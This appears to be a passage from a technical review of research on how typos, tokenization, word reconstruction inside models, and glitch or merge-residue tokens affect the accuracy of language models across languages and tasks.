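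Altered numbers might explain most of the accuracy that the larger models lost to swap typos. Outside mathematics, swaps lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without reasoning by only about 2 points on average, which is well within random variation. On GSM8K, the scores fell by 18 and 15 points. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern, with a stable score on BoolQ but a 13-point drop on GSM8K. Keyboard noise lowered its score by only one point on each. These results would make sense if swaps reordered digits but keyboard noise left them alone because the program's map of neighbouring keys covered only letters. The paper doesn't specify which keys the map includes, but Zhu and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check this and rerun the test with numbers protected.

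A further experiment shows that where typos occur matters more than how many there are. Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems with an added irrelevant sentence and put swap typos either in the parts needed for the answer or in an equally long piece of the irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points with typos in the needed parts and by 2.5 points with typos in the irrelevant text, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. The needed parts include the problem's quantities, so the experiment can't show whether the larger loss came from misread words or altered numbers.

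### Tests that protect numbers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided the digit problem by leaving numbers free of typos, whether written as "3" or "three". Their program, MulTypo, also imitates typing more closely. It uses each language's keyboard layout, puts typos more often in long words and towards the end of a word, and swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands.

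The team tested 18 open models from three families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, in up to 12 languages. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, two kinds of multiple-choice question, school mathematics and translation. With one typo for every ten words, the versions tuned for chat lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their score on text without typos, where a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%. Larger models lost less in two of the three families. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

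Language made a bigger difference than model size. In English, OLMo lost 3.0% and Qwen 5.6%, while Gemma's score rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.5. In Russian, Gemma lost 11.9% and OLMo 15.8%. Qwen lost 17.5% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models lose less accuracy in languages where they were trained on more text and the script is familiar. This fits most of these figures, although Russian is not rare in training data.

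Mathematics was still one of the more sensitive tasks, even with its numbers intact. At seven typos for every ten words, the Qwen models fell from about 40% to about 27% on school mathematics. The losses were much larger in the English test by Zhu and colleagues, where Qwen3.5 fell from 84.5% to 19.1% on GSM8K when keyboard noise hit only three words in ten. Protecting the numbers is an obvious possible reason for this gap, but it may not be the only one, since the models and languages also differ.

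### Korean and Japanese

Typing errors in Korean and Japanese are a different kind of test, because a single wrong key can damage the text more visibly than in English.

Korean groups its letters into blocks, one for each syllable. A typing error can turn one valid block into another, as when "gam" loses its last letter and becomes "ga", or break a block up and leave loose letters on the screen. Lee and Lee applied five kinds of error to 35,030 exam questions at five rates, the highest affecting a quarter of the syllables (or, for missing spaces, a quarter of the spaces). They left the answer options unchanged so that a model couldn't fail just because it couldn't match its answer to a garbled option. The largest loss in accuracy was 10.0 points, for EXAONE-7.8B, a model from the Korean company LG. It was more fragile than the smaller EXAONE model when letters were out of order. Two much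 larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, also lost more to errors inside syllables than to missing spaces.

People usually type Japanese in Latin letters, which a program called an input method editor then converts into Japanese script. Mibayashi and Ohshima point out that this conversion can magnify a typing error. For example, typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) produces a meaningless string of characters. The researchers tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions, with errors in about 10% of the eligible characters or words. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% when letters were swapped and to 54.2% when wrong letters replaced right ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 70.8% to 64.3% and 61.5%, respectively.

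Other Japanese errors had little or no effect on accuracy. Choosing the wrong word among several that sound alike lowered the average by 0.4 points. In one question this turned "currently" into "original sin", and the model still gave the right answer, presumably because the rest of the question was about Nintendo controllers. Errors from typing English words in Japanese mode did not change the average, even though they turned "tanh" into a mixture of scripts.

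The wrong-letter errors in this study are harsher than most real slips. The program replaced a vowel with any vowel and a consonant with any consonant, regardless of where the keys are. For example, "tango" ("word") became "hango", although t and h are not next to each other on the keyboard. Because the conversion happens on screen as people type, many would notice a meaningless string and fix it before sending the question.

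### Legal and medical questions

A wrong answer about a tenancy or a chest pain can do real harm, so several teams have tested typos in legal and medical questions. Some of these teams give stronger warnings than their evidence supports.

Lou and Shin are concerned with people who go to court without a lawyer and may ask a chatbot for help. They put typos into 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and gave them to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. Accuracy generally fell and the ranking of the models changed, but for some models accuracy didn't always fall as typos increased. They chart the accuracies but don't give the exact figures. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either way, and Lou and Shin say they don't seek to draw substantive conclusions.

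The typos were also dense. The mildest setting put one typo in every four words, but the paper's example of that setting has 14 of its first 32 words damaged ("lease select ll statements taht do nt apply"). GPT-4.1 nano evidently detected the typos, since it began several answers with "Likely a typo..." despite an instruction to give only the answer.

The medical results are mixed. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT, on judging the sentiment of a text, sorting medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about patients' notes. Of 24 combinations of model, task and typo rate, 4 scored higher than on the clean text, 11 scored less than 5% lower, and 9 scored between 5% and 50% lower. Removing words did more harm, with 4 of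 24 combinations losing more than half of their score.

A higher score on a damaged text doesn't necessarily mean the model gave a better answer. Joshi and colleagues describe an abstract about gallbladder cancer that the benchmark labels as a digestive disease. The model classed the clean version as a tumour. It chose the expected label when the researchers had changed key terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", though the paper doesn't say whether they used typos, sound-alike words or deletions. The change hid evidence for "tumour", a reasonable answer that the benchmark counted as wrong.

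The best-known medical study, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), from MIT, examined how changes to a patient's message that have nothing to do with the illness affect a model's advice. Press coverage presented it largely as a study of typos. Windows Central, for example, warned in the headline of *Is Microsoft's new AI still "4x more accurate than human doctors"?* that typos in medical prompts "could be catastrophic". According to that article, the study tested GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and the medical model Palmyra-Med, and the changes made them 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise a patient not to go to hospital.

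But the changes also included extra spaces, inconsistent capital letters, exclamation marks, colourful language and hedges like "possibly". The figure is for all these changes together, so we can't tell from it what typos do alone. A hedge may even be a sensible reason to judge a symptom less urgent.

The study raises the possibility that a model could read every misspelled word correctly and still give different advice because the message looks careless or informal. Measuring accuracy on exam questions would not detect this. MIT News quotes Gourabathina as saying that developers often test these models on medical exam questions and then use them for tasks that are "pretty far from that".

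### Typos that people really make

A program made nearly all of these typos, and it can differ from a person in how often it makes errors, which errors it makes and which it leaves uncorrected.

Most of the tests contain far more errors than ordinary writing. In the Associated Press reports that Church and Gale used, about one word in 2,000 contained a typo. Hurried users make more errors than professional journalists. Joshi and colleagues cite research that found typos in roughly 14% of health searches. If these searches average three words (an assumption, since they give no length), about one word in twenty contains a typo. Zhu and colleagues used that as their lowest rate, and keyboard noise at that rate still lowered their small models' accuracy by about 8 points. People who write to a chatbot in full sentences may well make fewer errors per word, but the studies give no figure for this.

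The mix of errors matters too. Lee and Lee compared their five categories with a collection of 729,755 real Korean input errors, some typed and some spoken. The table sets the shares among the typed errors beside the average loss for EXAONE-7.8B, the most fragile of their four main models:

| Error | Share of real keyboard errors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 43.5% | 0.3 |
| Wrong letter | 39.5% | 3.5 |
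| Missing final consonant | 19.6% | 3.9 |
| Repeated letter | 12.9% | 1.9 |
| Letters out of order | 3.9% | 5.8 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because an error can belong to several categories.) Counting all five types of error equally gives an average loss of 3.1 points for this model. Weighting them by their real shares gives about 2.3 points, roughly a quarter less, because the most common error is almost harmless and the most harmful one is rare.

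Zhao and colleagues directly compared artificial and natural errors by giving Gemma 3 4B questions with three kinds of error: naive typos that ignore the keyboard layout, typos simulated by MulTypo, and real errors restored by reversing corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. People had found MulTypo's errors more natural than the naive ones, accepting an average of 10 of 15 English sentences compared with about 5 of 15. On school mathematics, with 10% of words affected, the model scored 46.9% with naive typos, 53.3% with the Wikipedia errors and 53.8% with MulTypo's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because similar ones appeared in their training data.

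This only partly supports the view that random typos exaggerate the problem. The paper says that the harm from MulTypo is generally between that of naive typos and that of real errors from Wikipedia. But its own results don't support this, because the Wikipedia errors did more harm than MulTypo's in 13 of 15 comparisons. At a rate of 70%, the mathematics score was 38.8% with MulTypo and 16.4% with the Wikipedia errors, close to the 12.0% for naive typos. However, Zhao and colleagues note that the Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replaced a word with one that means something different, and a model can hardly answer the original question when its meaning has changed.

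People also correct many typing errors before they press send, and phones correct some automatically. This should remove the most obvious errors and leave those that look like real words. Zhao and colleagues modelled only physical keyboards and left touchscreens and automatic correction to later work.

There is some evidence that capable models lose little accuracy to realistic typos in English. The Gemma models lost nothing in English at one typo per ten words, and Llama 3.3 lost only one point to keyboard noise on each of two benchmarks. But GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 11 points to keyboard noise on BoolQ, where Llama 3.3 lost one. Either GPT-5.4 is less robust despite being newer and generally stronger, or 100 questions are too few to tell.

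A more direct test would be to collect real messages to a chatbot, have people correct only the typos, and compare the answers to both versions. None of these studies did that. The newest ChatGPT model they tested is GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has released others since.

Even a small average loss in accuracy can matter when software acts on a model's answer without human review. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that choose from a list of options, such as which department should handle a complaint, and give a probability for each. A company can let the software act alone whenever the probability is above a threshold, and set that threshold so that, say, 95% of those decisions are right. Brom and Weigang found that thresholds set on clean text didn't give the intended accuracy when the text contained ordinary typing errors. They also found that a single typo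 could change a decision even when the model had given it a probability of 0.9999.

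## What happens inside the model when a word is broken up

Zhu and colleagues' small models still answered about six in ten questions correctly when one word in ten had a typo. The rest of the question probably made up for the damaged words sometimes, but models can also reconstruct a word from its pieces. Researchers study how they do this by reading the numbers inside a model while it processes a broken-up word, or by changing those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

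### How a model rebuilds a word

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adjusts the list of numbers that represents each token. The list starts as the token's embedding, and researchers call the later versions hidden states. Most layers have two parts. Attention passes information to a token from the tokens before it, weighting some more than others. A feedforward network then adjusts each token's hidden state separately, using patterns the model learned in training.

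Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last piece of a broken word is the first point where the model has all the pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) therefore examined the last piece, using Llama 2, an older open model with 32 layers. They split words that the model normally receives as one token into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they compared the hidden state of the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. If the hidden state of "ts" was closest to the embedding of "cats", the model had in effect put the word back together.

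The researchers rarely recovered the whole word in the first few layers. The success rate peaked at more than 80% around layer 15, and they recovered 93% of the words in at least one layer. When they added, dropped or swapped letters instead, the peak was only about 40%, and they recovered 66% of the words in at least one layer. The rates probably differ because "ca" and "ts" still spell "cats", while the pieces of a misspelled word don't spell the word the model has to find.

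Many correctly spelled words have no token of their own, so there is no embedding to compare them with. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state of each such word's last piece and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. When the hidden state came from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 wrote the right word 64% of the time, although it had never received a hidden state as input. It failed on 22.6% of the words whichever layer the hidden state came from.

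The model seems to rebuild the word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-piece word attends strongly to the first piece, much more than a whole word attends to the word before it. That attention then drops by up to 90%. In the layers that follow, the feedforward networks add a vector close to the embedding of the whole word, and a few layers later that vector dominates the hidden state.

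To check that the second step matters, Kaplan and colleagues cut words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feedforward outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5% of the layers. The share of words the model recovered fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random made little or no difference. They also asked for the capitals of countries whose names they had cut in two. Llama 2 got 88% right, compared with 95% for uncut names. Random deletions lowered this to 74%, and deleting the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model therefore uses the rebuilt word to answer, at least when the spelling is correct, since these tests didn't include typos.

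### When every word arrives as single letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, went to the extreme and fed whole questions to three newer models one letter at a time. They then counted how many of the question's normal tokens they could find among the five closest matches at any letter. These are the results for a set of easy science questions:

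| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Points lost with single letters | Tokens recovered in the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 35.8 | 69.9% |

The researchers also blocked attention between letters of the same word. Accuracy dropped substantially if the block began in the early layers and much less if it began later. Blocking it in only the first five layers reduced the number of recovered tokens in all three models. This fits the first step that Kaplan and colleagues described.

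Removing the rebuilt words from the hidden states produced a similar pattern. In Llama 3.2, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, but removing them there did a lot of harm. Later layers held most of the tokens, but removing them there hardly mattered, presumably because the model had already used them.

But the table shows that the recovery score is a poor guide to robustness. Qwen2.5 had the lowest score and lost the least accuracy, while Llama 3.2 had a higher score and lost about 15 times as much. Qwen2.5 may store rebuilt words in a form that this method can't detect, or it may not need to rebuild many of them.

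Within the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models recovered fewer tokens in the early layers and were less robust. On the same questions, the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points. But larger models are better at most things, so we can't tell from this whether better recovery makes them more robust.

### The same text, cut differently

Unlike a typo, splitting the same text into different tokens leaves its letters unchanged. If the model always picks the most probable next token, any change in its answer must therefore come from the split.

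Splitting the same text into different tokens sometimes changes a model's answer. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the same programming problem split in 256 different ways. Only 13 of these versions led to a correct program.

Jain and colleagues also used copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in training to see how this sensitivity develops. They recut about half the tokens in a set of programming problems and measured how far the hidden state at the end of the problem moved. In the early and middle layers, the shift shrank a lot during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, but didn't disappear. In the final layer, the average shift grew.

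That exception makes the result harder to interpret. The final layer differs from the one before it only by a step that rescales the numbers, yet their trends go in opposite directions. Some of the change may therefore reflect the overall size of the numbers inside the model, which also changes in training, rather than how similarly the model treats the two cuts.

A second test by the same team avoids this problem. They showed OLMo-2 a recut passage from Wikipedia, followed by the same passage with its normal tokens, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Its average loss was about 2.5 nats per token without the first copy and 0.06 with it, which means the typical probability it gave the correct next token rose from about 8% to 94%. Such a large gain would be very unlikely if the model had processed the recut passage as gibberish. Early in pretraining, the recut copy helped much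 less.

#### What post-training adds

The biggest improvement on recut programming problems came after pretraining, when the developers fine-tuned OLMo-2 on examples of instructions and good responses. The model also got much better at normally cut problems at this stage, so much of the gain may just reflect greater skill at the task. Jain and colleagues measured this stage only by whether the programs worked, so we don't know if the hidden states also became more alike.

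Zheng and colleagues found a more specific reason why fine-tuning helps. When they gave a model without fine-tuning a recipe request split into single letters, its reply began "I aam glade tio hear". But such models do recognise the words. When asked to repeat an oddly cut word and correct any typos, Llama 3.1 got 90.8% right before fine-tuning and 92.0% after it. Neither version could reliably tell an oddly cut word from a misspelled one, scoring 48.2% before fine-tuning and 55.8% after, where guessing would give 50%.

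Both versions seem to recognize the words but treat them as misspelled. Before fine-tuning, a model continues text in the same style, misspellings included, while a chat model is trained to write a clean reply to a messy question. To test this, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with and without the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. With the markers, 79% of the words in its replies to letter-by-letter questions were common English words, compared with 7% without them. Some of the robustness of chat models thus comes from keeping the question and the answer separate, and has little to do with reading broken words better.

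Splitting text in an unusual way can even help a model. Splitting words into letters raised Llama 3.1's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. On sums with ten-digit numbers, its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people do with commas, instead of from the left.

### Attention to the fragments

Zhu and colleagues propose that typos cause errors through "attention diversion". A typo breaks a word into unusual fragments, which draw too much of the model's attention and leave less for the parts of the question that matter. In one mathematics problem, fragments received 67% of the attention in four middle layers of Llama 3.1, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

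The average effect is smaller. When keyboard noise damaged one word in ten, tokens from those words received 8% of the attention in Llama 3.1, 10% in Mistral, 15% in Gemma 2 and 24% in Qwen3.5. For Llama and Mistral, this is no more than the damaged words' share of the text. The amount of attention diverted also didn't predict how much accuracy fell. In Llama 3.1, typos diverted less attention in mathematics problems than in yes-or-no questions about a passage, but reduced accuracy more. Typos in an irrelevant sentence also drew attention, though they hardly affected the answers.

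#### Taking the attention away

When Zhu and colleagues reduced the extra attention in Llama 3.1, its answers got worse, by up to 31 points in mathematics. They conclude that the model needs the fragments to work out the intended words, which fits what Kaplan and colleagues found about the early layers.

The test was crude, however, because it reduced attention to tokens according to how far their hidden states were from the average, whether or not they were fragments. An unusual but correctly spelled word, or a number, could easily be far from the average too, so the harm may have come partly from hiding useful parts of the question.

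#### Restoring the tokens and the attention

Their most informative experiment ran each mathematics problem twice, once clean and once with swap typos, and copied parts of the clean run into the other. They restored either the attention pattern, the embeddings of the clean tokens, or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy came back. A negative figure means that the model did worse than if they had left the typos alone:

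| Restored | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean attention | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Clean tokens | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three of the four models. Qwen3.5 had lost only 14 points, so a few answers could change its percentages a lot, and its results are too uncertain to interpret. Restoring the attention alone made performance worse, perhaps because it focused the model more strongly on the wrong tokens.

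Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage both the tokens and the attention, and that repairing only one isn't enough. The figures support this better for some models than for others. In Llama 3.1, the clean tokens alone recovered 56%, and the gain from adding the attention is well within the margin of error for 100 problems.

The way the tokens were restored may also explain why the attention had to be restored with them. The restored question had as many tokens as the misspelled one, so if a typo had broken "train" into three pieces, the model received "train" three times in a row. The attention repair included a correction that divided the attention among these copies. Without it, the repeated words may have confused the model in a way that the original typo didn't.

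Restoring the clean tokens also restores any numbers that the swap typos had changed, so part of the recovery may be unrelated to fragmentation.

### Does fragmentation cause the loss?

A misspelled question usually has more tokens, and more unusual ones, than a clean question. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues padded clean mathematics problems with neutral words until they were as long as the misspelled versions. Llama 3.1 scored 69.4% on the clean problems, 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with keyboard noise and 68.2% with swap typos.

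This experiment doesn't show that fragmentation helps or hurts beyond the added length, although they present the result as evidence that it hurts. Swap typos broke up words just as much as keyboard noise did, but the model did better with them than with padding. The average score for the two kinds of typo is 66.2%, the same as for padding, and with 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

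Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap typos don't fit, and rely instead on an analysis of 4,160 questions that the models had answered correctly in clean form. The more a question fragmented, the more likely the answer was to become wrong, even after they allowed for the question's length. The correlation is strong, but the analysis pools questions with typos in anything from 5% to 30% of the words. A question with more typos also has more fragments, more missing clues and more altered numbers, so fragmentation may partly be a proxy for the number of typos.

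Their comparison of different kinds of error, with 100 questions per task, also shows that the number of fragments can't be the whole explanation. These are the results of Llama 3.3 70B on the mathematics problems:

| Change | Words changed | Fragmentation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| Words that sound alike | 10% | 0 | 93% |
| Keyboard noise | 10% | 0.035 | 90% |
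| Swap typos | 10% | 0.048 | 79% |
| Scanning errors | 10% | 0.061 | 91% |
| Scanning errors | 20% | 0.154 | 93% |

The result for words that sound alike fits the theory. But scanning errors, in which software mistakes one printed character for another, caused almost no loss, even though they caused up to three times as much fragmentation as swap typos. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the fragments from scanning errors are more familiar to the model. This is plausible, since scanned books and documents are common on the internet, but another explanation is that only the swaps reorder the digits of a number.

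### How much a different tokenizer would help

The most direct way to find out how much the tokenizer contributes is to train the same model with different ones. Altıntaş and colleagues did this 14 times for their TokSuite project. The models have about a billion parameters each and share the same design, starting values and collection of training text. The researchers asked them very easy questions, such as how many continents there are, and measured what share of its clean score each model lost when they changed the wording. The table gives some of the results:

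| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Loss from noise in English | Loss from spelling and grammar mistakes in English | Average loss, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 14% | 4% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 14% | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 19% | 14% | 26% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 14% | 18% | 27% |
| Average of all 14 | | 15% | 11% | 24% |

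"Noise" here includes typos, scanning errors, stray spaces and characters that look alike. The last column also covers other languages and special formatting.

ByT5 is the most useful comparison because it splits all text into single bytes, so a typo can't break a word into strange fragments. It still lost 14% of its score to English noise, about the same as the average. If fragmentation caused most of the damage from noise, ByT5 should have lost much less. But it lost only 4% on spelling and grammar mistakes, compared with an average of 11%, so the tokenizer may matter more for those.

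These comparisons have limits. The general English questions derive from only 40 originals, so a handful of answers can account for a difference of a few points. Each model was trained on the same number of tokens, but ByT5's tokens are so short that its model was trained on 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 467 for the model with GPT-4o's tokenizer. As a check, the researchers trained four models on equal amounts of text and found similar patterns of robustness. The tokenizers also differ in several ways at once. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect TokenMonster did best because it represents a word in fewer different ways, for example with the same token whether or not a space comes before it, but they haven't tested this separately.

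The researchers conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size does. Their evidence is that models with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average losses of 26%, 26% and 22%. But the fall from 26% to 22% is as much as the one-billion-parameter model would have gained from switching to any other tokenizer except TokenMonster. The researchers also name noise, the category that includes typos, as the exception to their finding that size makes little difference.

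### Is tokenization brittle?

People often describe tokenization as brittle, and in one sense the experiments support this. Splitting the same text into different tokens can change a model's answers, and blocking the steps by which a model rebuilds a word makes its answers worse. Both experiments changed one thing and observed the effect, so their results are evidence of causation.

The evidence that fragmentation is the main reason typos do harm is much weaker, because it consists mostly of correlations. A rough comparison between two of the studies even suggests otherwise. Zheng and colleagues randomly changed how whole questions were split into tokens, without changing any letters, and Llama 3.1 lost an average of 14 points on BoolQ, PIQA, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues put typos in only one word in ten, and the same model lost about 15 points on the same four benchmarks. If fragmentation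 caused most of the harm, splitting the whole question differently should have lowered scores far more than misspelling a tenth of its words.

The two teams used different prompts and got different clean scores, so comparing their results can't settle the question. In a contrary result, Jain and colleagues found that OLMo-2 solved more programming problems with typos than with unusual cuts, though they put typos only in the English descriptions, not in the code.

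The wrong letters are probably a large part of the problem, because they leave the model with less information about the word however the tokenizer splits it. Researchers could measure this by giving a model the same misspelled word split in several ways. If its accuracy hardly varied, a better tokenizer wouldn't help much with typos.

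## Word endings and rare tokens that models handle badly

A typo may do more harm if it produces a token that rarely appeared in the model's training data. A token that a model handles wrongly, typically for this reason, is called a glitch token. The best-known examples are odd strings, unrelated to typing errors, that people tried out on ChatGPT in 2023.

### The strings of 2023

Early that year, users noticed that ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front, as the word "distribute". When someone asked whether the writer G. K. Chesterton wanted to SolidGoldMagikarp the wealth of industrial civilization, ChatGPT answered as if the question were about distributing wealth, without mentioning the strange word.

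The string was common enough in the text used to build OpenAI's tokenizer to get its own token, but it was almost absent from the text used to train the model. Training therefore barely adjusted the token's embedding, which probably happened to lie close to the embedding for "distribute". ChatGPT occasionally read the string as "disperse" instead, which fits this explanation.

GPT-4 had similar trouble with " davidjl". Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* reports that when users told the model to repeat the string, it treated the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token may come from davidjl123, the username of someone who had posted 163,477 times in a Reddit forum for counting.

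A change of tokenizer fixed the problem with " SolidGoldMagikarp" but not with " davidjl". *SmartyHeaderCode*, a 2023 forum post, reports that cl100k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into the common tokens " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", which GPT-4 handled without difficulty. But " davidjl" was still a single token, and it still failed. The post also reports that a search of 2,000 tokens near the end of the new vocabulary found two more that the models couldn't reliably repeat, "SmartyHeaderCode" and "APolynomial".

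Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many rare tokens from cl100k_base. OpenAI changed the vocabulary again for GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o models failed on new tokens, including several that apparently came from Chinese advertisements and one Chinese character that seemed to make the model stop writing.

None of these accounts includes a test of " davidjl" on GPT-4o or a later model, so it's unclear whether those models still mishandle it. Anyone can use OpenAI's public tokenizer library to check whether the string still has its own token, but only testing a model can show whether the string causes errors.

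There is little good evidence about the newest models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) says that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but cites only forum posts. The Claude post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a different problem. If a user types "see the below" and a dash, with nothing after it, Claude responds as if the missing text were there. Those words are all common, and the post's author suspects that Claude is completing an unfinished prompt. The GPT-6 post is a bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens, which could have other causes.

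### How a vocabulary gets rare tokens

Byte pair encoding counts how often two units occur side by side, but not how many different documents they occur in. A single repetitive file can therefore create tokens that are useless everywhere else. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for computer code, to single files. One file of solutions to the word game Wordle, sorted by dialect, added tokens for varieties of Swiss German to the vocabulary.

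Another file had left a long token made from the dummy text "Lorem ipsum" without its spaces. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) points out that this token also misspells "ipsum" as "ipum", so it wouldn't be useful even to another programmer who ran the same words together.

A reader of *SmartyHeaderCode* found "useRal", "useRalative" and "useRalativeImagePath" next to one another in the vocabulary of OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer. Tokenizers split most misspelled words into pieces, but this misspelling of "relative" was so frequent in the text used to build this one that it got three tokens.

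A rare token is harmless if the model's training text contains enough examples of it, so it matters how closely that text matches the text used to build the tokenizer. GPT-NeoX, an open model, used the same text for both, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 badly under-trained tokens in it. OLMo, which uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 178. Similarly, they confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J, which another group trained with GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself.

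Some rare tokens are pieces of common words. Chizhov and colleagues built a tokenizer from computer code and recorded how many projects contained each merge. Some under-trained tokens came from a single project, but "perty", "verride" and "urrent" came from many. Programmers often write "property", "override" and "current", but the tokenizer rarely uses the pieces once it has tokens for the whole words.

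### Leftovers from longer words

These pieces are merge residues, and they are much more common than strings like " SolidGoldMagikarp". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, an early account of them, traced the origin of almost every token on a 2023 list of glitch tokens, partly by searching a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. One token on the list was " practition", left over from "practitioner".

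A typo can expose a rare token, as when "asssembly" splits into "ass" and "sembly". The two pieces stay separate because the tokenizer has no merge that joins them.

Sun and colleagues use two measures to find such tokens. The first compares how often a token survives with how often it disappears into a longer one:

R = F1 / (F1 + F2)

F1 is the number of times the token appears in a body of text once the tokenizer has finished cutting it. F2 is the number of times it has become part of a longer token. The toy text about rain and trains from the first section gives these values:

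| Token | F1 | F2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai | 2 | 12 | 0.14 |
| ain | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| rain | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| train | 4 | 0 | 1 |

"Ain" has the lowest possible score because it never remains a separate token, while "ai" remains one only in the two instances of "tail". "Rain" scores much higher because it is a word itself as well as part of "train".

A low R isn't enough to identify a leftover, because the suffixes "ing" and "ous" also end up inside longer tokens most of the time. Those suffixes are useful because they attach to many different words, while "elocity" nearly always follows a v and "ruptions" follows only a few beginnings, such as "cor".

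The second measure, neighbour entropy, captures this difference. For each token, it looks at which tokens come immediately before it and how often:

S(left) = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of the token's appearances with a particular left neighbour, and the sum runs over all left neighbours. If the neighbour is always the same, p is 1 and the entropy is 0. The entropy rises as the neighbours become more varied. Sun and colleagues calculate the same figure for the right side and keep the lower of the two, since a leftover needs to be predictable on only one side.

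Whenever "ai" survives in the toy text, it has a t before it and an l after it, so its entropy is 0. It counts as a merge residue if the cut-off for R is 0.25, the value that Sun and colleagues use for standard tokenizers. For tokenizers of OpenAI's type, they require R to be below 0.05 and the entropy to be below 3.5. They don't say which base of logarithm they used. An entropy of 3.5 is equivalent to about 11 equally common neighbours in base 2, or about 33 with natural logarithms.

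In o200k_base, the vocabulary of GPT-4o and later models, 17,340 of the 128,856 English tokens fall below the cut-off for R, and 10,337 of those (8.0% of all English tokens) also fall below the cut-off for entropy. Tokens count as English if they contain only basic Latin letters, digits and common symbols. For the other five tokenizers in the study, the share below both cut-offs ranges from 4.1% to 10.4%.

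These percentages depend on the cut-offs and on the text the researchers counted in, a large collection of English web pages. When they counted in computer code instead, the shares for OpenAI's and Qwen's tokenizers were about a sixth lower, probably because some pieces that are useless in ordinary English are useful in code.

### What the leftovers cost

Sun and colleagues also tested how much these tokens harm a model's answers. They took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts, and put one error into each. They chose every error so that it would produce a merge residue, either through a misspelling like "asssembly" or through a symbol next to a word, as in ".assembly". They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. (It has nothing to do with the F1 in the formula for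 R.)

Qwen-3-8B lost 1.78 points and the larger Qwen-3-32B lost 0.98. These losses are small, given that the researchers designed the errors to target the tokenizer's weaknesses. An ordinary typo would produce a residue less often.

The losses also include the effect of the misspelling itself. To separate this from the effect of merge residues, the researchers tokenized the same misspelled questions again without using any residues. The letters stayed the same, so this is close to the test suggested in the previous section. The new tokenization raised the smaller model's score by 0.50 points and the larger model's by 0.18.

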